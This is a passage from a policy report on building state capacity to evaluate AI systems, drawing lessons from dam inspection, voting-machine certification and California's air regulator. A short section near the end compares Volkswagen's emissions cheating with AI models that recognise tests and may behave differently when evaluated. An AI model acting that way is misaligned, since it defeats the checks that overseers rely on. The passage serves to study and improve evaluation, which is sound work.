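The third row matches a permanent post whose holders stay four years on average, so converting half of the fellows to permanent staff would remove the disadvantage of the fixed term. The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year federal fellowship for people starting technology careers, was designed to give fellows who completed the program successfully the chance to move to a permanent career post.

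A fellow can move into a permanent job only if a funded post is open when the fellowship ends. Govern For America's *AI x Talent* (2025), which drew on interviews with officials in 13 states, found that state AI leaders had generally requested teams of three to five people and that many expected to wait several budget cycles for them. A two-year fellowship could end before then. New Jersey has removed a smaller obstacle. State ethics rules normally bar new employees from working on matters involving their former employer for a year, but the 2026 law exempts people who come to the authority from certain nonprofits that already work for the state. The exemption doesn't cover people who come from AI companies, which seems right for anyone who might evaluate those companies' products.

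With overlap, the state pays two people for six months out of every eighteen, so each post costs a third more than it would with one person at a time. In return, the state gets continuous coverage. Each person still provides eighteen productive months for two years' pay, as they would without the overlap. The successor may also learn faster while the previous tester is still there.

Written methods are even cheaper, and they can remain useful for years. Vermont's AI task force met from 2018 to 2020 and produced a report. The state returned to the report in 2022, and the legislature followed its recommendations by creating a permanent AI council and division. When Vermont later built an AI tool to check code, its staff described each security rule and what violated it in enough detail that someone who had never met them could run the same check. For a bias test, the equivalent would be the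 code, the definition of each data field, and a list of excluded records with the reasons for excluding them.

### Fellowships and volunteers

Govern For America, a nonprofit, places recent graduates in state and local agencies for two years. It placed nearly 100 fellows between its founding in 2018 and April 2025, or about 14 a year nationwide. They worked in fields such as health, career education and early childhood, so many were probably not in technical jobs. *AI x Talent* gives no figure for how many stayed in government. One who did, Harrison MacRae, now directs emerging technologies for Pennsylvania and oversees its generative AI strategy. His career shows that a fellowship can lead to an important state job, but not how often it does.

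Applicants don't seem to be scarce. Govern For America cites a survey of about 2,700 students in which government jobs made up 7.4% of graduates' applications in 2024, up from 5.5% the year before. All the universities that Govern For America itself surveyed had federal agencies at their career fairs, but only four had relationships with state or local governments.

Supervision is harder to find. State officials worried about the time senior staff would spend coaching recent graduates, and one said new IT staff had historically taken up to five years to contribute fully. A fellow doing one narrow task would surely learn faster. But a state with no experienced evaluator has nobody to notice a junior evaluator's mistakes, so fellowships are better for expanding an evaluation unit than for starting one.

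Massachusetts has something close to a retention figure. In 2024 the state worked with Northeastern University to mentor 15 students. They planned to build a chatbot for users of Boston's transport service for disabled people, but found that riders wanted to talk to a person, so they built a tool to help call-center staff find answers. Several students later returned to the state for internships or full-time jobs. Three or four of them, at least a fifth of the original group, joined its AI team, although some may have come back only as interns.

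Shorter placements make sense only if a high share of fellows move into permanent jobs. Soto and Downing (2026), in *New Jersey, Virginia Can Lead the Nation By Building ‘AI Resilience Cohorts’*, propose that each state take six early-career technologists for ten months, at $65,000 each. Administration would bring the total to $450,000 per state, paid from federal workforce-training money that governors control. No state has yet used that money for such a fellowship. Soto and Downing sensibly include time for moving fellows into permanent jobs, and they ask states to create junior technologist grades so that those jobs exist.

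However, if fellows need six months to learn the work, as assumed earlier, each would do only four months of productive work. At $75,000 per fellow including administration, a year of productive work would cost $225,000, about the same as a mid-career evaluator in the ten-person unit described earlier. If fellows needed only three months to learn, the figure would fall to about $129,000. The program would therefore be an expensive way to get evaluations done, but it could be a reasonable way to recruit people who then stay.

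Science-policy fellowships put scientists in legislative offices, usually for about a year. *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (Shields and Eje, 2026) reports that very few state legislators have a background in AI and recommends adding technical knowledge among legislative staff. A fellow could make sure that a bill gives the enforcing agency access to auditors' data and money for a statistician. The fellow would be gone by the time the audits needed checking, so their lasting contribution would be in the text of the law.

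U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit with nearly 11,000 volunteers, gives governments technical help. With New Jersey's labor department, it used AI to help launch a Spanish-language application for unemployment insurance. The average time to apply fell from more than three hours to 28 minutes, and the state reports that Spanish speakers now take no longer than English speakers. Volunteers suit a project like this, which has a clear end. They are less suited to checking a hiring tool for bias, because they would need confidential records and might have to defend their findings in court a year later. Many volunteers presumably work in the technology industry, so the state would also have to check for conflicts of interest.

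Governments can also recruit from volunteer organizations. Maryland's senior adviser for responsible AI, announced in June 2026, came from U.S. Digital Response, according to GovTech's *Maryland’s New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment* (2026). Maryland first filled the post in October 2023, so its first adviser stayed less than three years, about as long as a Colorado fixed term.

### Former federal technologists

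The federal layoffs of 2025 should have been an opportunity for states to hire. The federal government had planned to hire more than 3,000 AI specialists and supporting staff between April 2024 and September 2025, mostly for the Defense Department. In March 2025 it closed 18F, an in-house team that built software for federal agencies, putting people with the right experience on the job market.

It is uncertain how many of them went to state governments. Careers like Cole's show that the move is possible, but Cole, who once advised the Obama White House, joined New Jersey's innovation office years before the layoffs. Timing probably limited the numbers, because someone who has just lost a job needs another within a few months, and a state without an open post may need a whole budget cycle to create one. New Jersey's authority, which can hire outside the civil service, was created almost a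 year after 18F closed.

### Building services and evaluating AI

The Digital Service Network defines a digital-service team by its skill in user research, product management and data-driven decisions, and by its mandate to improve online services for the public. A team can meet that definition without having anyone who can run a significance test. Pennsylvania's digital team, for example, built a lookup tool for a tax and rent rebate program for older residents, according to Digital Government Hub's *Digital Service Teams 101*. People who do this work learn how agencies buy and use software, which an evaluator needs to know, but they don't learn to measure error rates.

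Most of the testing states have done on their own AI measures whether employees find it useful. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in 14 agencies, who estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes a day. Their estimates can't show whether its summaries of documents were accurate. Colorado's IT office judged that about 60% of the state's generative AI projects had met expectations, but a project can meet expectations without being accurate or fair.

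Two unnamed states came closer to outcome testing by comparing the AI's output with a standard other than user satisfaction. One tried using AI to draft parts of police reports and found that the model had trouble distinguishing a gun an officer had drawn during an incident from one the officer had found in a car afterward. The other tested AI predictions of when bridges would need repairs and found them as good as those of the best existing system, but officials had more difficulty reviewing the reasoning behind them. Neither project tested a model for dangerous abilities, and state AI leaders told Govern For America that they still lacked adequate measures of bias.

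Colorado came closest to giving a central technology office a real evaluation duty. In December 2025, its IT office asked for $5.2 million and 33.8 posts across the government to comply with the state's first AI law. The office would get 3.5 of these posts and carry out impact assessments and initial audits of agencies' systems. The legislature's budget analyst recommended refusing the whole request. *Staff Figure Setting FY 2026-27* (McLeer, 2026) gives the reasons.

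McLeer's main complaint was that nobody knew how much work there was. Legislators had asked for a list of the systems that the law covered, but the office had not supplied one. The office had estimated that the courts would need 9.3 posts, but the courts asked for half a post. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as an AI system, since the executive's broad reading might include older software. McLeer added that agencies had requested no money for the law the year before, so they could presumably manage without it. Any new evaluation unit runs the same risk if its staff start the work in their spare time, because the budget office may conclude that the unit doesn't need more staff.

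The office's estimates also suggest that its "audits" would have been shallow, consisting mostly of document review. It expected a review to take 7.5 hours on average and the work to require 2.5 full-time staff. Working 2,000 hours a year each, they could review about 670 systems. In a day, a reviewer can read a vendor's documents and ask some questions, but can't obtain a year of benefit decisions and test them for bias. Colorado's later switch to a disclosure law removed much of the need for these positions.

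The same office had better evidence for its request to fund accessibility work. Agencies had used one-time money to raise their website accessibility scores from 86.4% to 94.6%, and the office could warn that they might lose this progress when the money ran out in June 2026. A state that wants AI evaluators could have its first fellows gather similar evidence by listing the systems that make decisions about residents and testing a few properly to see how long it takes.

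## Dam inspection and voting-machine testing: duties without steady funding

States were inspecting dams and approving voting machines long before anyone asked them to check AI. In both fields, lawmakers acted after a public failure, then provided less money as attention moved elsewhere. That can leave an agency with an unfunded mandate, a legal duty without enough money to carry it out. An inspection program can fail because it has too few staff, but also because the law is too weak or the owner of a dangerous dam ignores the inspectors.

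### Dam inspectors and federal grants

California started one of the first state dam safety programs in the 1920s, after the St. Francis Dam collapsed and killed more than 400 people. State engineers now review plans for new dams, inspect existing ones and order repairs. About two-thirds of US dams are privately owned, and the owners have to pay for the repairs.

State dam safety budgets in 2023 ranged from nothing in Alabama to $24 million in California and averaged $1.57 million, according to the *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks* from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO), which represents the regulators. California accounts for about 30% of the total, so the average for the other states is closer to $1.1 million. Budgets had grown by about 60% in ten years. The average state had about ten inspectors and a budget of about $157,000 per inspector, which also covered all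 other program expenses.

| Program | Regulated dams | Staff | Dams per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average state, 2023 | 1,734 | 10 inspectors | 173 |
| Texas, June 2025 (non-exempt dams) | 4,147 | 36 | 115 |
| Michigan, May 2020 | about 1,060 | 2 engineers | 530 |
| Michigan, July 2021 | about 1,060 | 5 | 212 |
| Michigan, May 2025 | about 1,060 | 8 | 133 |
| Michigan, if it fills the posts in its 2026 budget | about 1,060 | 12 | 88 |

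The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because some include managers. The Texas row also leaves out exempt dams. Lancaster's *Dam Safety Updates* lists 3,237 of these, none in the most hazardous class, and including them would raise the Texas figure to 205 dams per employee. Texas completed 302 inspections in nine months. At that rate, inspecting all the non-exempt dams would take about ten years, although the most hazardous presumably come first.

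States are better at supervising dam construction than at checking existing dams. Measured against a national model program, they scored 98% on overseeing construction, modification and removal in 2023, but 65% on inspection, risk assessment and enforcement, according to ASDSO's *Dam Safety in the States* (2024). Unlike a construction project, an old dam has no permit applicant pressing the agency to act.

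Federal grants help a little. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) planned to divide about $7.5 million in 2026 among Puerto Rico and every state except Alabama, which is not eligible, according to its *FY 26 National Dam Safety Program-State Assistance* (2026). The average grant would be about $150,000, roughly what a state spends per inspector. FEMA tells applicants that states cannot afford adequate staffing without federal help, but in most states one more inspector would not determine whether staffing is adequate, though it would matter a lot to a state with two engineers.

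The grant rules are better than the amounts. To qualify, a state must spend at least as much of its own money on dam safety as it averaged over the previous two years, so it can't replace that money with federal funds. The grant also can't exceed four times what the state commits. A federal program to support state AI evaluation could sensibly copy both rules, though neither would help much in a state that had always spent very little.

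States can't spend these grants on repairs. Congress provided more than $4 billion for repairs in 2021, but the federal government later rescinded or diverted much of it, according to ASDSO. ASDSO now estimates that rehabilitating all nonfederal dams would cost $209.6 billion. Inspectors are finding problems faster than owners fix them. The share of high-hazard dams (those whose failure would probably kill someone) in need of repair rose from 6% in 2005 to 19% in 2024, though some of that increase may reflect better inspection.

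### Michigan before the Edenville Dam failed

In May 2020, after heavy rain, the Edenville Dam in central Michigan failed, followed by the Sanford Dam downstream. The floods displaced more than 10,000 people.

Michigan then had one dam safety engineer in Lansing, another in Cadillac and a manager who spent part of their time on dams. A peer review, ASDSO (2020), counted this as 2.3 full-time posts. Dam owners had to submit inspection reports every three to five years, depending on the dam's hazard level. Bridge Michigan reported that, with so few state engineers, contractors hired by the owners often did the inspections.

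The state had received at least two warnings. In 2006 an informal audit by the state officials' association recommended two more full-time posts. In 2018 the American Society of Civil Engineers repeated that advice in a report card on Michigan's infrastructure. The report card listed 3.3 posts in the unit. If the two counts used the same method, the unit lost a post between the second warning and the disaster.

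After the floods, Governor Gretchen Whitmer told the state's environment department, EGLE, to investigate the failures and the wider dam safety program. EGLE commissioned the peer review and set up a 19-member task force, which made 86 recommendations in February 2021. The peer reviewers thought the two engineers were experienced and doing their best, but called the program "extremely understaffed". They recommended 11 people, including a manager, six engineers and two enforcement officers.

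The reviewers included current and former state dam regulators, who could be expected to favor hiring more regulators. But they recommended a staff of six engineers, which would have meant about 177 dams per engineer, almost exactly the national average.

They also found that for decades Michigan had seldom enforced its rules rigorously. The dam safety program sat several levels down in a department whose mission statement didn't mention public safety. Hiring more engineers would not have been enough to fix these problems.

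### How much the staffing mattered

Edenville Dam produced hydropower, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), not Michigan, regulated it until 2018, when FERC revoked the owner's license after a long dispute over the dam's ability to pass a large flood. In *How dam safety has changed 5 years after the mid-Michigan floods*, Homsi (2025) told the head of the state's dam safety unit that the owner had received many notices of violations and done little about them. FERC's engineers regularly inspect the dams it licenses. The owner's conduct, and FERC's failure to change it for years, had nothing to do with how many engineers the state employed.

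The dam failed less than two years after the state took responsibility for it. In that time, the state had difficulty getting the files and technical history from FERC, according to the peer review. Thin staffing probably did some harm here, because taking over a troubled dam means reading decades of engineering studies and deciding which ones to believe, and the two engineers had about a thousand other dams to look after. But a bigger team would still have had to wait for the files.

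Michigan's law was also weak. Its standards for the size of flood a dam must withstand fell short of the national model. Owners of high-hazard dams didn't have to prove they could afford to maintain them, and the state had no dedicated emergency fund for making a dam safe when its owner wouldn't. A full staff could have found more violations and issued more orders, but it couldn't have held Edenville to a flood standard that wasn't in state law.

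The physical cause makes the value of extra inspections even less certain. An independent team of forensic engineers concluded that loose, wet sand inside the embankment had suddenly lost its strength, a process called static liquefaction. Someone walking along the top of the dam would be unlikely to notice that risk. A detailed re-evaluation of the design and materials would have had a better chance of finding it, but Michigan didn't require owners of high-hazard dams to do one. The peer reviewers recommended that the state add this requirement.

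So I wouldn't read Edenville as a disaster that three or four more inspectors would have prevented.

Extra staff would have helped most alongside a rule requiring detailed re-evaluations, because the state needs someone who can read and challenge them.

### Whether Michigan's money lasted

The posts have lasted so far. The unit had five full-time experts by July 2021 (Daily Mining Gazette, *Dam Safety Unit doubles staff to bolster enforcement, compliance efforts*, 2021) and eight people by May 2025. The state budget that legislators passed in July 2026 added four more positions (House, *Dam safety reforms, millions for repairs advance in Michigan Legislature*, 2026). If the state fills them, the unit will exceed the 11 people recommended in 2020. The unit has also kept at least some of its experience, since Luke Trumble, one of its two engineers in 2020, was running it five years later.

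The repair money was less steady. For fiscal year 2022 the legislature gave the program about $43 million for grants to dam owners and $6 million for emergencies. By May 2025 the grant money was running out, and Trumble told Homsi that the program would stop taking applications that fall unless it got more. EGLE's *Michigan leaders push for dam safety regulation updates* (2026) reports that the grants had paid for 56 projects by the end of 2025, including 20 dam removals, and estimates that the state's dams need another $1 billion. The July 2026 budget provided $4 million for emergency repairs and $5 million for dams the state owns.

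Grants also made enforcement easier. Trumble said the unit could now "dangle the carrot before we swing the stick", and that most owners cooperated. When they didn't, the state could use the emergency fund to do the work itself, and by 2025 it was removing two dams this way.

Changing the law took longest. The legislature finished the reforms on December 1, 2026, more than six years after the floods, and sent the last bill to the governor (Hermani, 2026, *Michigan dam safety reforms sent to Gretchen Whitmer for signature*). The two bills raise flood standards, increase inspections and require owners to show that they can afford maintenance. Trumble had warned that stricter standards would make some compliant dams noncompliant, so the larger unit will also have more work.

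### The Help America Vote Act and certification

The disputed presidential election of 2000 prompted government action on voting machines, as dam failures had on dam inspection. Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which set requirements for federal elections and gave states money to meet them. The act also created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to distribute the grants and certify voting systems.

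The commission has administered more than $4.35 billion in these grants since 2003, according to EAC's *HAVA Grant Programs* (2026). Of this, $1.4 billion came between 2018 and 2024, in response to worries about election security and then the pandemic. Most of the rest came in the first few years. Occasional large grants are a reasonable way to buy machines, but machines also need maintenance, security checks and eventually replacement, and a state can't hire permanent testers with a grant that may not be renewed.

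The commission's future has been uncertain at times. In June 2011 the House voted on a bill to move the commission's essential functions to another agency, but the bill failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Help America Vote Act and Elections Reform*.

To get a voting system certified, a manufacturer chooses a laboratory accredited by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission and pays it to test the system against federal guidelines. The laboratory reports to the commission, which decides whether to certify. States don't have to take part, but many require certification by law. This arrangement costs the public little and gives states access to testing that few could organize on their own. But the laboratory's customer is the company whose product it tests, and the same problem may arise with the private evaluators in California's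 and Illinois's AI laws.

The guidelines change slowly. The commission adopted version 2.0 in 2021. When Commissioner Hovland later testified in writing to a House committee, only two systems had been certified to that version and five more were in testing.

### California's 2007 review

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, decided to re-examine voting systems the state had already approved. She contracted with the University of California, which recruited specialists from its own campuses, other universities and private companies. According to the California Secretary of State (2007), the plan was for three teams of about seven people, including security experts who had never worked on voting machines and might see them afresh.

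The teams examined systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the university's Davis campus, led a review of accessibility for disabled voters and the red teams, which tried to break into the systems. David Wagner of the Berkeley campus led the examination of the documents and the source code, the human-readable instructions from which software is built. The source code let reviewers look for the cause of a weakness instead of guessing at it from the machine's behavior.

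The review was due to start in mid-May but began on May 31, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The university delivered its first reports in late July. Bishop considered lack of time the study's major problem, according to Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review*.

A reliable cost figure is hard to find. Twenty-one people working for two months would provide 3.5 person-years of work. At the $196,000 a year assumed earlier for an AI evaluator, that would cost about $690,000 today. The true figure was probably higher, because the red teams alone had at least 13 members.

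The red teams were able to compromise the security of all three voting systems (Bishop, 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*). Critics called the tests unrealistic, with some justification, because the testers deliberately ignored the locks, seals and procedures that counties might use to protect the machines. The tests therefore didn't show that anyone could easily steal a California election. But the source code reviewers found deep weaknesses in all three vendors' software, and one of them, Matt Blaze, argued that the red teams had succeeded because the built-in protections didn't work. With such weak built-in protections, counties would have had to rely almost entirely on procedures to keep the machines secure.

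Within days, on August 3, Bowen withdrew the systems' approvals and reapproved them with conditions, six months before the state's presidential primary. For example, if a machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service, manually audit every vote cast on it and reinstall its software before using it again. Hart's machines, which were less vulnerable in some ways, got somewhat lighter conditions.

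A fourth manufacturer, Election Systems and Software, submitted its InkaVote Plus system too late for the university to review. Bowen withdrew the system's approval as well and hired a private firm to organize the tests. The firm's subcontractor reviewed the source code and tried to break into the system, and the state conditionally approved it in January 2008, according to documents from the California Secretary of State. The company gained nothing by being late, because the system could not be sold or stay in use in California without the state's approval.

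### Why certification missed the weaknesses

The new federal program wasn't to blame for these failures. It took full effect only in January 2007, according to EAC's *Voting Equipment*, and the three systems had gone through an earlier scheme run by an association of state election directors. That scheme also used private laboratories paid by manufacturers.

Payment is the obvious explanation, since a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers, and the university teams had no such worry. But the laboratories were also doing a different job. They checked whether a system met a list of written requirements, while a red team looks for any attack that works, including ones nobody thought of when writing the list. Access to source code can't be the whole explanation, because the laboratories had it too.

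California changed who paid for the testing, who did it and how they did it all at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. The method probably mattered most. A laboratory paid by the state would likely have missed many of the same weaknesses if it had been given the same checklist. A good red team paid by a manufacturer might find them but be unable to publish them.

Some states have continued their own testing. Ohio commissioned a similar academic review later in 2007, and California still requires security and source code tests when a manufacturer seeks approval for a new system. Those tests are narrower than California's 2007 review, which brought in a large group of outsiders to re-examine systems already in use. Few states, if any, seem to repeat such a review regularly. The university teams returned to their own research afterward, so California got their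 findings but did not gain permanent staff who could do the same work.

### What carries over to AI

California's review is encouraging for states that want to test AI. The state had no specialists of its own, but within weeks it assembled some of the best in the country, got them access to confidential code and acted on their findings. A state could use a similar university contract to test a hiring tool or benefits system.

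Similar access to AI systems would be harder to get. Voting-machine companies needed Bowen's approval to stay in the California market, but AI developers can generally release a model without a state's permission. A state has more leverage as a customer, because it can make testing a condition of the contract.

Michigan's experience suggests that a state should fund evaluators, give them legal powers and pay for remedies at the same time. An evaluator who finds that a benefits system wrongly rejects applicants needs the power to demand the vendor's data, and the agency needs money to fix or replace the system. Michigan hired people within a year but took six years to strengthen the law. A state might not even hire people for an AI program, because the harm can be easier to ignore than a flooded town. People rejected by a biased hiring tool, for example, may never find out why.

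The biggest difference between dams and AI systems is how quickly they change. An inspector responsible for 173 dams who inspects each one every four years does about 43 inspections a year. If dams changed every three months and needed a new inspection each time, the same person could cover only about 11. Steady funding of the kind that California's air regulator has for its vehicle-testing laboratory would help, but the workload would still be much larger than for dams.

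The same applies to testing on the scale of the 2007 review. Its planned staffing was a little over one person-year per system, and the findings stayed useful for as long as counties kept the machines. Suppose three AI developers each release a new model every three months. Staffing each review at the same level would require 14 full-time people and about $2.7 million a year, even if a model were no harder to test than a voting machine. Each review would also take two of the three months before that developer's next release.

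A state could save work by retesting a system only after it changes significantly. This is fairly easy with voting systems, because the manufacturer has to submit each new version for approval. But an AI vendor can replace the model behind a hiring tool without the employer noticing, so the state would need to require vendors to report such changes and have someone who can judge which ones matter.

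## California's air regulator and its vehicle-testing laboratory

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) has had steadier funding than most dam inspectors and more power than the laboratories that test voting machines. It runs its own vehicle-testing laboratory, has more than 2,000 positions and can keep a new car off the California market. It is the strongest example of an American state building technical testing capacity, although it missed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions for more than five years.

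### How California got its own standards

California started a statewide air pollution program in 1954 and added a Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board in 1959, according to the California State Archives' *Inventory of the Records of the Air Resources Board*. In August 1967, Governor Ronald Reagan approved a law that merged the two into one board, according to CARB's *History*. California had eight years of experience regulating cars when Congress considered who should set the standards.

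Federal law bars states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must waive that ban for California unless one of three narrow exceptions applies. In a June 2026 complaint, the California Attorney General attributed the waiver provision to the state's existing expertise and its severe air pollution. California has an interest in this flattering account, but Judge Howell's opinion in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency* (2026) also notes that the state began statewide efforts a decade before the federal government did.

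The EPA has granted California more than 75 waivers, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026). Other states may copy California's standards but can't write their own. Oregon, for example, can have stricter rules than the federal ones without building a laboratory.

### The laboratory and its engineers

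A manufacturer needs CARB's certification before it can sell a new model in California. Manufacturers run most of the required tests themselves and send the results to CARB, which checks them and repeats some of the tests. In a standard test, a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds with the car's wheels turning on rollers, while instruments measure the exhaust.

CARB dedicated its current laboratory, in Riverside, in November 2021. It replaced one in El Monte that was nearly 50 years old. DieselNet (2021) put the cost at $419 million, including $108 million for equipment, and reported that $154 million of the total came from Volkswagen's fines. The building was to hold 460 staff, according to InlandEmpire.us' *California Air Resources Board to Break Ground Headquarters in Riverside*.

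The laboratory is also expensive to maintain. It has more than 1,000 pieces of equipment, according to a May 2025 agenda from the California Senate Budget Committee. CARB had $4 million a year for maintenance and supplies and asked for another $8 million, which would bring the annual total to about 11% of what the equipment cost.

The governor's proposed budget for 2025–26 gave CARB 2,120 positions and $1.19 billion, more than half of it for grants and other payments to outside bodies. The California state budget's *3900 State Air Resources Board* shows 1,232 of the positions in the program for vehicles and other mobile sources. That program's operating costs were $346 million, or about $281,000 per position. Many of its staff write regulations, enforce them or run incentive programs, so the number who test vehicles is far below 1,232.

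The same document lists new posts by job class, which allows a rough estimate of pay.

| Job class | Budgeted salary per new post |
|---|---|
| Air Resources Supervisor I | $150,000 |
| Staff Air Pollution Specialist | $138,000 |
| Air Resources Engineer | $127,000 |
| Air Pollution Specialist | $120,000 |
| Information Technology Specialist II | $118,000 |
| Automotive Emission Test Specialist III | $67,000 |

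CARB has solved the job-classification problem that a state would face when hiring its first AI evaluator. It can advertise for an Air Resources Engineer, with duties and a pay range that fit the work, and offer promotion within the same field. The engineers' pay is only about 9% below the midpoint of the range that Britain's AI Security Institute advertises, and CARB faces less competition for staff. CARB can also give routine work to test specialists, who earn about half an engineer's salary, because the procedure is settled. Model testing has few settled procedures, so the work would be harder to divide this way.

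The earlier estimate of just under $2 million a year for a ten-person AI unit was probably too low. It added 40% to salaries for benefits and overheads, but at CARB benefits alone add about 38%. At CARB's operating cost per post, ten people would cost $2.8 million a year.

Figures on how long CARB's engineers stay are hard to find. The agency evidently prefers permanent staff, since it asked to convert 57.5 limited-term positions into permanent ones. State officials told the legislature's budget analysts that limited-term positions made it harder to attract and keep qualified people. The analysts accepted this, but pointed out that permanent positions commit the state to salaries and pensions even if the work runs out.

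### Who pays for it

General taxpayer funds cover less than 1% of the operating costs of CARB's mobile-source program. Nearly half comes from the Motor Vehicle Account, which drivers pay into through registration and license fees. Another 19%, or $64 million, comes from the Certification and Compliance Fund, which collects fees from the industries CARB regulates.

Individual certification fees can be small. The California Code of Regulations' *Certification Fees for off-Road Mobile Sources* set the base fee for one category of off-road engines at $2,256 per engine family (a group of similar engines) for the 2023 model year, with discounts for low sales. An engine maker that dislikes CARB's findings can't take its fee to a more lenient regulator, whereas a voting-machine company chooses and pays its laboratory.

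Fees haven't made CARB's finances secure. The Certification and Compliance Fund was due to spend $66 million in 2025–26 and collect $41 million. Even with an $8 million transfer from another fund, its balance would fall from $25 million to $8 million. The Motor Vehicle Account faced a $148 million deficit unless the state acted.

Fines are even less predictable. CARB's Air Pollution Control Fund received $424 million in penalties in 2023–24 but was projected to receive $10 million in each of the next two years. The governor's budget also included a $300 million loan from this fund to the state's general fund, so money from polluters can be diverted to other uses. Relying on fines also means that a regulator loses income when it deters violations.

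In 2025 the governor proposed letting CARB charge fees to almost anyone it regulates. The legislature's budget analysts recommended rejecting this as too broad. A court had already stopped CARB from collecting fees under its rule for transport refrigeration units. That September, the California Legislature's *SB 153* (2025) authorized CARB to charge a fee specifically for those units. A state that wants AI companies to pay for evaluation should write the fee into the law from the start.

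### How Volkswagen passed the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. The US limit for the Volkswagen cars was 0.07 grams per mile.

Volkswagen's software could detect a laboratory test because the test was predictable. On rollers, a car goes through a known sequence of speeds while its steering wheel barely moves. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When the readings matched a test, it ran the emission controls fully, and on the road it switched to settings that made them less effective.

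Outside researchers found the first evidence. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The ICCT hoped to show European regulators that diesels could meet strict limits. The university's team put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at CARB's laboratory.

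The team published its results in May 2014 but could not explain them. CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and for more than a year its executives blamed technical issues, Ewing (2015) reported in *Volkswagen Denied Deception to E.P.A. for Nearly a Year*. In December 2014 the company agreed to recall the cars and update their software.

To check whether the update worked, CARB tested a 2012 Passat in the laboratory and on the road in May 2015. It found some improvement, but not enough, according to the Cars.com timeline *VW Diesel Crisis* (2015). CARB's engineers then devised a new laboratory test that repeated one part of the standard driving schedule. In a September 2015 letter, CARB told Volkswagen that NOx kept rising during this test, even though the equipment that removes it was hot enough to work.

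On July 8, CARB shared its results with Volkswagen, and none of the company's technical explanations accounted for them. CARB and the EPA then said they wouldn't certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which couldn't be sold without certification. On September 3, Volkswagen admitted the deception. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported that all three generations of the cars had a second calibration "intended to run only during certification testing". Carmakers may adjust emission controls for heat or engine load if they disclose the adjustment. *VW Diesel Crisis* explains that the EPA treats an adjustment as an illegal defeat device if it weakens the controls outside testing and isn't needed for safety or to start the engine.

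The EPA said in its notice that about 482,000 cars in the United States emitted NOx at up to 40 times the limit. At 20 times the limit, a car driven 10,000 miles a year emits 14 kilograms of NOx, compared with 0.7 kilograms at the limit. CARB estimated the excess in California at thousands of tons.

The affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, so the cheating went unnoticed for years while CARB and the EPA kept certifying new models. CARB kept using the test that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to pass. A lack of money is unlikely to explain the failure, since CARB was spending more than $200 million a year on its mobile-source program around the time of the scandal, according to the California state budget's *3900 Air Resources Board*.

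But without CARB, Volkswagen might have kept making excuses. The university had the road measurements but no power to make the company explain them. CARB could run further tests to rule out innocent explanations, and then withhold approval the company needed.

CARB also told manufacturers that it would immediately start using special driving cycles in addition to the standard tests, according to a copy of its letter in the forum thread *Volkswagen Group Massive Emissions Fraud Scheme*. Manufacturers can't easily program a car to recognize these cycles if they have never seen them.

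### AI models that suspect a test

An AI model can also detect signs that it is being tested, a problem that Britain's AI Security Institute studies. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize a test and change the car's behavior, but a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so a model that detects a test isn't necessarily cheating.

The model may also behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. And if it suspects a test just as often in real use, its suspicion can't help it tell tests from real use, so an evaluator would need to know both rates.

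Even so, the practical problem is similar, because good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognized the test. The closest equivalent to driving the car on the road would be comparing the model's behavior in tests with records of its real use, but the developer holds those records, and they contain users' private conversations. A state could check a hiring tool more easily by sending made-up applications through an employer's ordinary website without telling the vendor. CARB's experience suggests doing some of this testing routinely, before anyone has reason to suspect the vendor.

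### Which of CARB's advantages an AI evaluator could have

CARB had leverage over Volkswagen because cars needed its approval before they could be sold in California, a power that states largely lack over AI. If a state had to approve each frontier model, a slow or understaffed office would hold back harmless products along with dangerous ones. Approval also wouldn't guarantee safety, since CARB certified Volkswagen's diesels for years even though they violated its emissions limits. More realistically, a state could require approval only for certain uses, by testing the AI it buys and making employers use only approved hiring tools.

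Carmakers design cars to meet California's standards because its market is too large to give up, and the states that copy those standards add to the pressure. California and New York might have similar influence over AI developers. A small state probably wouldn't, because a company could block its residents without losing much revenue. But the state could copy a larger state's rules and rely on that state's testing, as Oregon does with cars.

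**Fee income** is probably the easiest advantage to reproduce. If five frontier developers shared the $2.8 million cost of a ten-person unit, each would pay $560,000 a year. If the ten people did full model testing, at the British institute's spending per head, each developer would pay about $1.8 million. They could easily afford either sum. In California, a fee that covers the reasonable cost of regulating a company needs only a majority vote in each house of the legislature, while a tax needs two-thirds. The main weakness is the small number of payers, since the unit would lose a fifth of its income if one developer left or won a lawsuit against the fee.

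CARB can use its instruments and trained staff for a long time because a gram of NOx is the same every year and for every manufacturer. Nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a frontier model is, and a hacking test that is difficult today may be trivial for next year's models. Bias testing is closer to emissions testing, because the impact ratio and the significance test don't change when the vendor updates its software. Stability also has a drawback. Volkswagen could prepare for the emissions test only because it knew what the test would be. A state would do well to keep some tests fixed for comparison and vary the rest.

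CARB was 48 years old when Volkswagen confessed to cheating on emissions tests. A new AI unit can become useful sooner by borrowing methods and hiring experienced people. But it needs a legal duty that lasts long enough for staff to learn the work, and even CARB can no longer count on its own duty lasting that long.

### Congress and the courts

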